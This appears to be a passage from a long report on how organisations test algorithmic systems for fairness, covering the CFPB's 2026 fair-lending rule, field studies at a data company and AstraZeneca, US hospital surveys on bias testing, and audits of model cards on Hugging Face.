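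The CFPB argues that Congress did not write an effects test into the Act, and that the Federal Reserve was wrong to infer one from the law's history. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that Elena Grigera Babinecz, a lawyer and former CFPB fair lending official, thinks this argument is strong before the current Supreme Court. Consumer advocates reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, words that the Supreme Court has read to cover effects in employment law (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*). A second lawsuit against the rule began on 29 October, and NCLC is among the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

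Under the rule, the disparate impact test, the search for alternatives and the justification memo no longer have a basis in Regulation B. Reviewers still have to look for proxies, because using one to deliberately favour or harm a group remains unlawful. Lenders must also still send notices to applicants they refuse, so some form of explanation check remains.

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so mortgage lenders can still face them. The invented bank makes small personal loans, so the Act does not help its applicants. To bring a disparate impact claim, they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of federal law, or rely on state law.

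Examiners had begun to drop disparate impact before the rule took effect. At a 2025 webinar, the CFPB said it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed’s 2025 Interagency Webinar*. The OCC has also removed it from its examinations, according to Ncontracts, which sells compliance software. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact too, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). If Black and colleagues' interviewees were right about what drives fairness testing, these decisions may matter more than the wording of the regulation.

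There is little evidence of what lenders did next, and most of it is prediction. American Banker expected many to keep their programmes, because claims can reach back five years and a future Democratic administration could revive the reviews. A loan refused in August 2026 could still lead to a claim in the summer of 2031, more than two years into the next presidential term. Bank Director's *AI Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* reports that Mark Wuchte, a risk adviser at the accounting firm Baker Tilly, predicted that most banks would continue testing and some would scale it back. Advisers like Wuchte earn money from compliance work, so they have some incentive to predict that it will continue.

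The one piece of evidence about what banks actually did concerns lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, not model tests. *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) reports that some banks had ended these programmes before regulators issued guidance against them in August 2026. So banks can move quickly when they sense a change in Washington. But we should not assume that they also dropped their fairness tests. These tests are confidential and do not attract the same attention as public programmes based on race, which exposed banks to a new legal risk.

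State law gives lenders the best reason to keep testing. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, including one that it had done too little to reduce an AI model's disparate impact. California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). But the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate impact rule, which it says pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

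A lender's test records exposed it to claims, but they also protected it when federal examiners expected to see a search for less discriminatory alternatives. A lender that makes only personal loans, in states without strong fair-lending laws, now gets little of that protection. If examinations were what kept lenders testing for fairness, these lenders should be the first to stop.

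## Field observation and case reports from single companies

Before a bank's reviewers test a loan model for fairness, someone has decided what the model should predict, and the reviewers may never learn how that decision was made. A researcher who interviews the data scientist for an hour may not learn this either, because the data scientist may remember the decision as a minor data problem. A researcher who sits in on the team's meetings for months can record the decision as the team makes it and notice when the team stops applying a standard it started with. Few researchers get this access, and the companies that grant it set conditions.

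### How a "good lead" became a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a large American e-commerce company, which it calls DataVector. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, led two projects and watched others. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

One project was for CarCorp, a subsidiary that collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells them to car dealers as "leads". CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying. A model can't predict "better" until someone defines it, and the staff did so in stages:

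1. They agreed that a good lead was a person the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the model would match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them.
3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, which left too little data for matching. The staff turned to credit scores, which they knew mattered to dealers.
4. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the model's task became to predict who was above 500.

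Every step solved a practical problem, but the last two also changed who might get a loan. Matching gave almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but with the cut-off, CarCorp might never pass on a person it placed below 500, even if some dealers had financed people like that before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook. The staff never openly discussed the ethics of the choice.

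A fairness check just before launch would have come too late to reopen that choice. Suppose 70% of the leads in group A and 40% of those in group B score above 500, and the model predicts this perfectly. A reviewer who compares error rates will find no errors in either group, but one who compares the shares passed on to dealers will get a ratio of 40 ÷ 70 = 0.57, well below 0.80, and may ask for a less discriminatory alternative. Lenders usually search for one by changing a model's inputs and settings, but every version they try will still predict who scores above 500. To find the matching approach, the reviewer would have to ask what else the company had thought of predicting.

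CarCorp never launched the model because it wasn't accurate enough to reliably separate people just above 500 from people just below it. The team decided against buying more data and stopped work about two months later, before anyone had to consider fairness.

Deng and colleagues contrast this case with studies from 2024 and 2025, in which many teams looked for bias while still defining the problem. That would be progress, but it may not catch a choice like CarCorp's, because a team can examine its data for bias and still treat a change of target as a technical matter.

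Even when a company explicitly commits to fairness, what it means by the word can change. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, studied a large multinational that had adopted AI to make its recruitment fair. They concluded that developing and using the system changed what people there understood as ethical, rather than simply making hiring more or less ethical.

### How colleagues came to trust a model

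*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) uses different pseudonyms, but the dates and many of the quotations match, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same company. It adds that the data scientist working on the car loan model deleted everyone in the 476–525 range from the data, and that the model was then right about 76% of the people it placed above 500.

CarCorp could not have deleted that range after launch, because it needed the model for people whose scores it didn't know. Suppose the model places 1,000 new people above 500, and 300 of them have actual scores in the deleted range. If the model is right for 76% of the other 700 (532 people) and half of the 300 (150 people), its overall accuracy is 68%. The data scientist admitted that the solution was imperfect, but a manager who saw only the 76% would have expected too much of the model.

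The business team held the model back, partly for a different reason. Because the data scientist had used a neural network, he could explain the method in general but not why the model gave a particular result. He thought such reasons were "not that important". His director suggested a pilot test instead of an explanation, and the business team refused even that. No policy required an explanation, but the data scientists needed the business team's cooperation, so its objection could block the model.

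In another project, a subsidiary wanted to know which customers were about to cancel. The data science team built two models, but only about 20% of the customers flagged by one and 30% of those flagged by the other were about to cancel. The director was disappointed, and a business analyst had hoped for 80% or 90%. The figures didn't improve, but over time the team stopped judging the models by them. It replaced its yes-or-no predictions with a list of customers ranked by risk, partly to "deemphasize the 30%", as the director put it.

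A good argument for the change is that if 5% of all customers cancel, a list on which 30% do is six times better than picking names at random. But the team adopted this more generous standard after seeing the results. Someone who interviewed the team only at the end might have heard just that it ranks customers by risk.

The business analysts called the results useful within minutes. They had not looked at any customer accounts, and the model's performance came up only once in the hour-long meeting. A list of the inputs that mattered most to the model persuaded them, because it matched what they already believed. One analyst asked why the top ten did not include an input that the business considered important. The project manager answered that this input might matter less now because the business already paid attention to it.

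That answer could be correct, but it means the explanation check cannot fail, because a familiar input counts as evidence that the model has learned how the business works and a missing one counts as evidence that it has found something new. The analysts at least agreed to a pilot, which could show whether the list helped them keep customers. In a different project, staff rejected a model whose results matched their own views completely, because they learned nothing new from it.

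Because Passi worked on the data science team, business staff hesitated to criticise it in front of him and told him things like "your team did its best". He and Jackson found that the company documented its code much better than its choices about data and models, and they started more detailed records of those choices. This changed the practice they were studying, probably for the better.

### AstraZeneca turns principles into procedures

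In November 2020, the board of AstraZeneca, a drug company that then had more than 76,000 employees, published five principles for data and AI. The company promised that its systems would be private and secure; explainable and transparent; fair; accountable; and "human-centric and socially beneficial". Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed what happened next for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

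The company let each business area design its own procedures and supported them with four measures:

- A compliance document broke each principle into more specific commitments. Under "fair", for example, staff would try to use "robust, inclusive datasets" and to treat people equitably.
- An online playbook explained how to develop, test and deploy AI systems, and which regulations applied.
- An internal consultancy advised projects, and an "AI resolution board" reviewed high-risk uses.
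- An outside firm audited how well the company was following its principles.

The commitments are more specific than the principles, but they don't define what counts as passing. Two teams could disagree about whether a dataset was inclusive enough, and both could cite the document. The board looks more like an approval step, but Mökander and Floridi don't report any of its decisions. They set out to describe the difficulties of introducing such procedures, not to measure the effect on AI systems.

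### Deciding what counts as AI

Before anyone could apply the rules, the company had to decide which systems they covered. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, recall "countless meetings" on this question. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for years. One manager said, "We are not doing any AI projects," and explained that the work was only large-scale analysis with standard statistics.

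AstraZeneca used examples instead of a strict definition to show which systems its rules cover. A t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, is exempt when a researcher uses it to analyse data, but an automated statistical test that helps decide which treatment group a patient joins in a clinical trial is covered. The company rates each covered system as low, medium or high risk, according to the harm it could do and how far it acts without human judgement. This approach is sensible because even a simple method can do serious harm if it decides something important.

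Examples don't provide a complete list of a company's systems. Without one, the outside auditors had to rely on the business areas to pick projects for close examination, and a manager could have offered a tidy project instead of a messy one.

### Units that disagree about risk

The business areas also meant different things by "risk". Many people in research and development worked with patients or their data and thought first of harm to patients. The commercial staff, who mostly used analytics software as a sales tool, thought of financial and contractual risk. If each group rates its own systems, "high risk" won't mean the same thing across the company.

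Systems from outside suppliers caused another problem. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee replied: "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." Mökander and Floridi argue that bought systems must meet the same requirements as those built in-house, or managers may outsource the sensitive ones. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the purchasing department's existing checks. That would let a company refuse a supplier that won't answer, which is easier before signing a contract than after.

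AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its AI principles and another year to introduce them. In late 2021 it had company-wide rules for AI, but some developers may never have seen them. When the audit took place, staff in some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document.

### What the audit examined

The audit lasted 14 weeks at the end of 2021. The auditors reviewed the company's overall procedures and examined selected projects more closely. They interviewed staff and read documents, but they didn't inspect code or datasets, or test what any system produced. One employee objected that the questions covered only basic assumptions and whether the paperwork was complete, and said "I don't see what this has to do with AI".

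The audit required less access to confidential material than a technical audit would have, and it could improve procedures for systems that the company hadn't built yet. The auditors also asked open questions that are harder to answer by ticking a box, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. But such an audit at the invented bank could confirm only that the bank has a fairness test and keeps the results on file, not that the ratio of 0.75 is correct. Mökander and Floridi accept that an audit without technical tests can't verify what effects AI systems have.

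The work took about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year, on top of about four full-time staff who had coordinated AI governance since 2020. That is little staff time for a company with annual sales of $26 billion, but a ten-person firm couldn't spare it.

Some of the benefit came before the auditors arrived, as managers talked to their teams about the principles and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show. Lenders prepared for fair lending examinations in much the same way. Those examinations recur, but a company that commissions its own audit can decide whether to have another. Several interviewees worried that colleagues were concentrating on the audit itself.

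### What AstraZeneca has reported since

AstraZeneca has emphasized speed in more recent public statements. Its chief data officer, Brian Dummann, told CDO Magazine about an "AI Accelerator" that brings together technology, legal, compliance and governance staff to approve new uses of AI faster. The magazine reports that processes that once took weeks or months now need to take hours or days. Dummann's team is also combining separate privacy, security and AI reviews into one assessment that shows where a project needs a closer look. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, the company has also introduced company-wide training, with an accreditation in generative AI.

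A single assessment could make the check harder to skip, as fairness questions on a privacy form did at another company. It could also make the check shallower, because a reviewer with only a few hours will probably rely on what the project team wrote. Dummann is describing his own company, and his interviewer in the podcast version of CDO Magazine's *Rewiring Governance for Speed* was from the software company Informatica.

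EY's success story *How a global biopharma became a leader in ethical AI* describes its audit of an unnamed drug company. This may be the AstraZeneca audit, so it shouldn't count as a second case. EY looked at a sample of projects and found that the company did not always manage their risks in line with its own principles. The client's head of AI governance said the findings had helped the company set minimum requirements for teams. EY sells such audits, but it had no obvious reason to invent the gaps.

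### Returning to the same developers

Researchers who can't stay inside a company can go back to the same people later, as Vaast did in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*. The study included 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023, and the 26 people mentioned earlier took part both times. Its subject was moral ambivalence, which developers feel when there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. CarCorp's choice between matching and a cut-off was such a case, although nobody there treated it as one.

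The 26 developers could still have felt that AI ethics was being taken more seriously even if their companies hadn't changed. If each of the 55 interviews in 2020 was with a different person, fewer than half of those people were interviewed again, and those who had lost interest in the subject may have been less willing to return. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also made AI a topic of public debate, which could have changed the developers' views regardless of what their employers did.

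### What companies allow researchers to see

DataVector's human resources and legal departments vetted the research plans. The company could decide what data the researchers collected, but it had no say in the analysis. Its staff could speak fairly freely because the researchers changed every name, but this also means nobody else can go back to DataVector to check the account or find out whether its practices have improved.

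AstraZeneca is named, so outsiders can compare its later statements with what Mökander and Floridi saw. But the company had a reputation to protect, and it funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through the University of Oxford. The researchers also signed a non-disclosure agreement with the auditor. They acknowledge that such ties can push researchers towards positive findings, and say they made their independence clear to everyone involved. Their report is more credible because it includes embarrassing details, such as the staff who hadn't heard of the rules. The article by Mökander, Sheth and colleagues is closer to an insider's account, since three of its five authors were AstraZeneca employees who had helped run the programme.

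A company that routinely ignores its own checks is unlikely to invite researchers in, so both cases probably show better practice than average. The most useful record for the next researcher to request would be a list of every system a review board has considered, with the board's decision on each and what the company launched afterwards. One of the health boards described earlier already records the outcomes of its reviews.

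## Surveys of how many organisations say they check

A researcher who spends six months inside one company learns how its staff make decisions, but not whether other companies work the same way. A survey can reach thousands of organisations, though each answers only a few questions. The best example is a survey of American hospitals, which use predictive models to estimate, for instance, which patients are likely to fall, miss an appointment or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

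Every year the American Hospital Association, a trade body, sends the chief executive of every US hospital a questionnaire on information technology and asks that whoever knows most about the subject fill it in. Questions on predictive models first appeared in 2023, and two teams published analyses of the answers that seem to disagree.

In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* article, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, as MedTech Dive reported. In September 2025 a federal health technology office published Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues' *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, which put the 2024 figures at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Nearly all of the 30-point rise in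 the bias figure comes from a change of definition.

### How 44% became 74%

In both years, hospitals answered the same question about what share of their predictive models someone had "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". The possible answers were all, most, some, few, none and don't know. Both sets of figures therefore describe tests on local data and leave out hospitals that use no models.

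The difference lies in which answers count as a yes. The Health Affairs figures match hospitals that tested all or most of their models, and Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) quotes the article as saying that fewer than half "systematically evaluated models for bias". The 74% also includes hospitals that tested only some or a few. Chang and colleagues give both versions for both years:

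| Share of model-using hospitals that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Any models for bias | 73% | 74% |

On the looser definition, bias testing already stood at 73% in 2023, so the definition accounts for 29 of the 30 points and the extra year for one. For accuracy, the definition accounts for most of the 21 points and the year for two. The remaining two points are the gap between 61% and 63% in 2023, which may come from how the two teams treated hospitals that skipped the question.

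However, the share of hospitals that met the stricter definition, testing all or most of their models, rose by 13 percentage points for bias and eight for accuracy. Both increases were statistically significant. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same surveys separately and found almost identical figures. The most likely explanation is that hospitals already testing some of their models began testing all or most of them, while few hospitals that had tested none started testing.

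The choice of denominator matters as much. In 2024, 21% of the hospitals that used models answered "don't know" to the question about bias, which leaves only about 5% that said they had tested none. The same set of answers can support all of these figures:

| Hospitals that tested for bias in 2024 | As a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models | All hospitals, including those without models | About 40% |
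| All or most models | Hospitals that use models | 57% |
| Any models | Hospitals that use models | 74% |
| Any models | Hospitals that use models and knew the answer | About 94% |

The 57% is the most useful of these figures. A hospital that has tested only one of its 20 models for bias counts towards the 74%, though that test does nothing for patients scored by the other 19. Leaving out the "don't know" answers is even harder to defend, because a hospital doesn't have much of a check if its best-informed person can't say whether anyone tested the models.

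Even the 57% depends on which hospitals count as users. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives a 2024 figure of 53%. It includes hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes and results, and sorts every user into either "most or all" or "none, few, or some".

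### Which hospitals check less

Hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system are about twice as likely as independent ones to test most of their models. Chang and colleagues' figures for 2024 show several such gaps:

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Tests most for accuracy | Tests most for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
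| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another records vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% |

The last two columns cover only hospitals that use models. Among these, independent hospitals are much less likely to check for bias, as 69% don't test most of their models, compared with 38% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. But only 37% of independent hospitals use models, compared with 86% of system hospitals. The share of all hospitals that use models without testing most of them for bias is therefore about 26% for independent hospitals and 33% for system hospitals. A patient is, if anything, more likely to encounter a model without consistent bias checks at a randomly chosen system hospital than at an independent one.

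Independent hospitals also did not share in the improvement between 2023 and 2024. The share that tested most of their models for bias went from 30% to 31%, and the share that tested most for accuracy fell from 44% to 41%. Among hospitals that belong to a health system, the share that tested most of their models for bias rose from 46% to 62%.

That pattern makes it unclear how many separate decisions produced the national rise. The survey counts hospitals, but a system's head office may choose the models, run the tests and answer the survey for all of its sites. If one chain of 100 hospitals changed its answer from "some" to "most", the raw figure for the 1,587 model users in 2024 would rise by about six percentage points. The for-profit hospitals reported 85% for both accuracy and bias in 2023 and 83% for both in 2024. Such similar figures suggest that a few chains gave one answer for many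 hospitals, though Chang and colleagues don't report results by chain.

Money and expertise probably explain much of the gap. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. Hospitals with staff who can build a model can usually test one too. But 80% of the hospitals that used models in 2024 got at least some from the company that supplied their health record software, and a small hospital may have nobody able to check the supplier's work. The supplier's own tests aren't enough, because a model that works well at a city teaching hospital may do badly among older patients in a farming county.

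Hospitals were also more likely to report testing if they used models to predict risks for inpatients than if they used them for billing. Nong told Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025) that billing and scheduling worried her more than clinical care, which regulators and malpractice lawyers watch. If a clinic double-books patients because a model predicts they will miss their appointments, those patients may get only five minutes with a doctor. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. Among hospitals that used models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024.

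### Who is accountable

In the 2024 questionnaire, 66% of respondents also said that a committee or task force for predictive models was accountable for evaluating models, 60% said department leaders, 56% another committee such as the one for clinical decision support, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Respondents could tick more than one answer, and only 3% ticked "none of the above".

Almost every hospital can therefore name someone, but 74% named more than one party and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. The comparison is more favourable to hospitals than their answers justify, because a hospital that ticks four boxes hasn't said who reviews whom, or who decides when the department head likes a model and the committee doesn't.

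The survey also had no question on whether these people could refuse a model. Three of the eight algorithm review boards that Hadley and colleagues described could not, yet all three would count as accountable committees here. The questions on accuracy and bias don't mention timing, so a hospital that launched a sepsis model in January and first tested it in June can truthfully say that it has evaluated the model. The 57% is therefore an upper limit on the share of responding hospitals that consistently check for bias before launch, and it includes an unknown number that checked only afterwards.

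### Generative AI in hospitals

Everson and colleagues found one hint that testing affects the pace of adoption. They looked at hospitals that used generative AI in their health record software in 2024 or planned to within a year. Hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch were 12 percentage points less likely to be current users than hospitals that did only one of these three things. Everson and colleagues suggest that the more thorough hospitals were more cautious. But hospitals that did none of the three were also slower, perhaps because they lacked the means to adopt anything quickly. A single survey also can't show that testing caused the delay.

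If thorough hospitals did wait, they probably didn't wait long. In 2024, 32% of hospitals had generative AI in their record software and 25% planned to add it within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 61% were using it there by 2025, or 77% counting tools outside the record software. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was listening to an appointment and drafting the doctor's notes.

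The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) extended its questions on testing to generative AI, but Richwine and colleagues report only how many hospitals use these tools, not how many test them. Even once reported, the answers will be hard to interpret because the survey's example of accuracy is sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model catches) for predictive models but the "usefulness of generated text" for generative AI. Useful text can still be inaccurate, as when a discharge summary saves a nurse ten minutes but gives the wrong dose.

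### Insurers, British financial firms and companies worldwide

Serban, van der Blom and colleagues' *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications* (2021) is the closest thing to a baseline for other sectors. They drew up a list of 14 practices and asked machine learning teams around the world which ones they followed. Adoption was low overall, very low for securing models against attack, and somewhat higher for explaining results to users. Like the surveys on security and at Microsoft described earlier, this survey covered respondents' own work rather than their employers' policies. Later surveys of organisations used different questions and respondents, so comparing their figures with those from 2021 doesn't show a trend.

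In the United States, state insurance regulators have surveyed car, home, life and health insurers through their national association, the NAIC. According to its press release on the health survey, nearly 92% of the insurers had governance principles for AI modelled on the NAIC's own, and insurers reported testing for bias and for drift, a decline in a model's performance as conditions change (NAIC). This is more encouraging than the account of the vendor in the lending study who had not seen regular bias testing in insurance, although having principles demands much less than testing a model.

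The definitions of AI differ between these surveys too. The NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) notes that the health survey deliberately counted generalised linear models as AI, unlike the car and home surveys. Generalised linear models are standard statistical methods that insurers have used for decades. A health insurer with nothing newer would count as an AI user while a car insurer using the same methods would not, so it would be a mistake to rank the two industries on the results.

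It is also unclear which insurers the 92% covers. In the NAIC's *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions* (2024), a company that doesn't use AI has to answer only about its plans to use it, and its answer determines how many governance questions it sees. The 92% may therefore describe mainly insurers that already use AI, although the press release applies it to all those surveyed.

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024). Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 84% said they had someone accountable for their approach to it. Yet 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because they had bought models from other companies, while 34% claimed a complete understanding. The 46% figure deserves more trust than the 84% because it is an admission of weakness.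 The use of bought models also suggests that many explanation checks at these firms rely on what suppliers tell them.

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2025), by Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, is the broadest of these surveys. It covered 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions, and rated each organisation's maturity by the measures it reported for managing risks such as discrimination and unreliable results. It found considerable progress, but also a gap between what organisations planned and what they carried out. Maturity ratings are a reasonable way to compare how much countries or industries have set up. They don't show who has the authority to stop a launch, because a company can have many measures that are all advisory.

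### Why the figures probably run high

People who fill in surveys like these answer on behalf of their employer. The hospital questionnaire asks for the names of the hospital and the respondent, and the association sells the data. An IT director who writes "none" next to bias testing is recording an embarrassing fact, perhaps about work the director was supposed to arrange. Nong and colleagues acknowledged that excitement about AI and concern about biased algorithms could have led hospitals to overstate their testing.

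In Nong's earlier interviews with 13 academic medical centres, only four (31%) described any consideration of equity in how they governed AI. These centres are generally among the best-resourced hospitals in the country, so they ought to do better than the national average of 44%. With 13 interviews the gap could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if people more readily tick a box marked "bias" than bring up the subject themselves.

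Respondents can also exaggerate without meaning to, because "evaluated" has no minimum standard. Suppose a hospital tests its sepsis model on 500 past admissions, 20 of which involved sepsis, and two of those 20 patients were Black. Two patients are too few to show whether the model works equally well for Black and white patients, but the hospital can honestly report that it evaluated the model locally for bias. The questionnaire's example of a bias test is whether false alarms are equally common across "different races, conditions, or other factors", so a hospital that compared only diabetics with everyone else could say yes too. A hospital could also say yes if its model failed the test and it put the model into use without fixing it.

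The share of hospitals responding to the survey fell from 58% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. If the 49% that didn't respond used models as often as those that did, the true share testing most of their models for bias could be anything from 29%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 78%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but Huang and colleagues found that non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent, and hospitals of those kinds test less.

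Analysts correct for uneven response rates by weighting. If only one in four small rural hospitals replies, each reply counts four times. Weighting lowered the estimated share of hospitals using predictive models in 2024 from 76% to 71%. It works only for characteristics that analysts can observe in every hospital, such as size and location. If two small rural hospitals differ only in that one has a doctor who cares about biased models, and only that one replies, weighting will make the error larger. State insurance regulators have a better remedy, because they can order companies to answer.

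Other errors make testing look rarer than it is. A radiology department may test its own software without telling the IT director, who then answers "don't know". The hospital questions also don't cover tests that a supplier ran on other hospitals' patients, however careful those tests were. Many tests could be missing, given that 21% of model users didn't know about bias testing, but counting them would mostly show that testing took place somewhere. It would give no reason to think that more hospitals have a check that can stop a launch.

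Exaggeration also distorts the change between years less than it distorts the figure for either year. If hospitals overstated their bias testing by ten points in both years, the reported rise from 44% to 57% would still reflect a real rise of 13 points. The rise would be misleading only if hospitals overstated more in the second year, which is possible because regulators were paying more attention to bias in medical algorithms at the time.

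More specific questions would help more than a larger sample. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks whether hospitals routinely use particular tools, such as an algorithm that flags bleeding in head scans, but it still asks only what share of all their models they have tested. It could ask when a hospital tested the head-scan tool, on how many patients, and whether the hospital has ever delayed or rejected a tool because of such a test. Inventing a rejected tool would be harder for respondents than interpreting "evaluated" loosely.

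## Audits of what model documentation contains

A hospital can report in a survey that it tested its models for bias without showing the results. A model card, a short document that accompanies a model, should include those results so that outsiders can read them. Researchers have now searched hundreds of thousands of public model cards. Unlike surveys, these audits don't depend on respondents' memory or candour, but they cover only what developers chose to publish.

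### What a model card should contain

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections. The last column shows what the invented bank might write about its loan model:

| Section | What the developer describes | The invented bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model | Version 1, built by the lending team |
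| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Small personal loans, not mortgages |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results | Demographic group, changes in interest rates |
| Metrics | Measures and cut-offs, and the reasons for them | Approval rate and accuracy at a cut-off of 620 |
| Evaluation data | The test data and why the developer chose it | Past applications, and loans from the following year |
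| Training data | The same details, where possible | Past loans only, so nobody the bank refused |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | 60% of group A approved, 45% of group B |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and steps to reduce them | The gap between groups, and the search for an alternative |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | Test again if interest rates move sharply |

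The model card has a place for fairness results and, in its "Factors" section, for robustness results. Mitchell and colleagues mention explanation methods only as a possible addition.

They ask for combinations of groups because comparing one trait at a time can hide discrimination. Suppose an employer tests a hiring tool on 100 people from each of four groups, and it selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. It selects 50% of Black applicants and 55% of white applicants, and 50% of women and 55% of men. Both ratios are 0.91, above the four-fifths mark. But the ratio for Black women compared with either white women or Black men is only 0.67.

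Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to go with a datasheet, a similar document that covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. A bank that buys a model could learn from the datasheet that all the training data came from another country, and use the card to see how the model performed.

Neither document has to reveal trade secrets. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that companies need not disclose proprietary training techniques, and accepted that some could not describe their training data. That made cards easier to adopt, but readers often can't tell whether a section is thin because the developer did little work or because it prefers not to share the details.

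### Cards written before and after a launch

A company could require a completed card before it launches any model. The invented bank's data scientist can't fill in the approval rates until someone has compared the two groups, so the rule would ensure that the fairness test is done before launch. It wouldn't make anyone act on the result, because a card with a ratio of 0.75 is as complete as one with a ratio of 0.95. To stop a launch, someone with the power to refuse it has to read the card. One of the health boards described earlier reviews documentation and can turn a model down.

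A card written after launch can still help users, but it comes too late to affect the decision to launch. It may also be less accurate. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) report in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that people forget details they didn't record during development, and that reconstructing them is slow and prone to error. For example, a data scientist may not remember why the team dropped an input months earlier.

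### How Hugging Face spread the format

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models for download. Each model has its own folder. Software folders traditionally contain a README, a text file that introduces the contents, and Hugging Face treats this file as the model card. This made cards common, because any developer who wrote a README was also writing a card. In October 2022 the site had 74,970 models, 43% of them with a card. By July 2024 it had 765,973, 60% with a card, and by mid-2026 it had nearly three million.

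It also lowered the standard for what counts as a card, because any README counts, even two lines on how to install a model. Most of these cards describe models that a bank or hospital might download and build on, and few describe a system that one has put into use. They are therefore better evidence about suppliers than about the organisations that launch the finished product.

### The 2022 audits

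*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 32,111 model cards that were on the site in October 2022. Its software searched headings and text for keywords, so a mention of CO2, for example, counted towards a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
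| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

More than half of the most popular models had no evaluation section. Developers who did report results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, which can't show a gap between groups. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but the cards often lacked the results users would need for a fairness or robustness check.

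The share of model cards with limitations or evaluation sections fell over time, but developers weren't necessarily becoming more secretive. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, and newcomers who uploaded an experiment with a short description would have lowered the share even if everyone else wrote as much as before.

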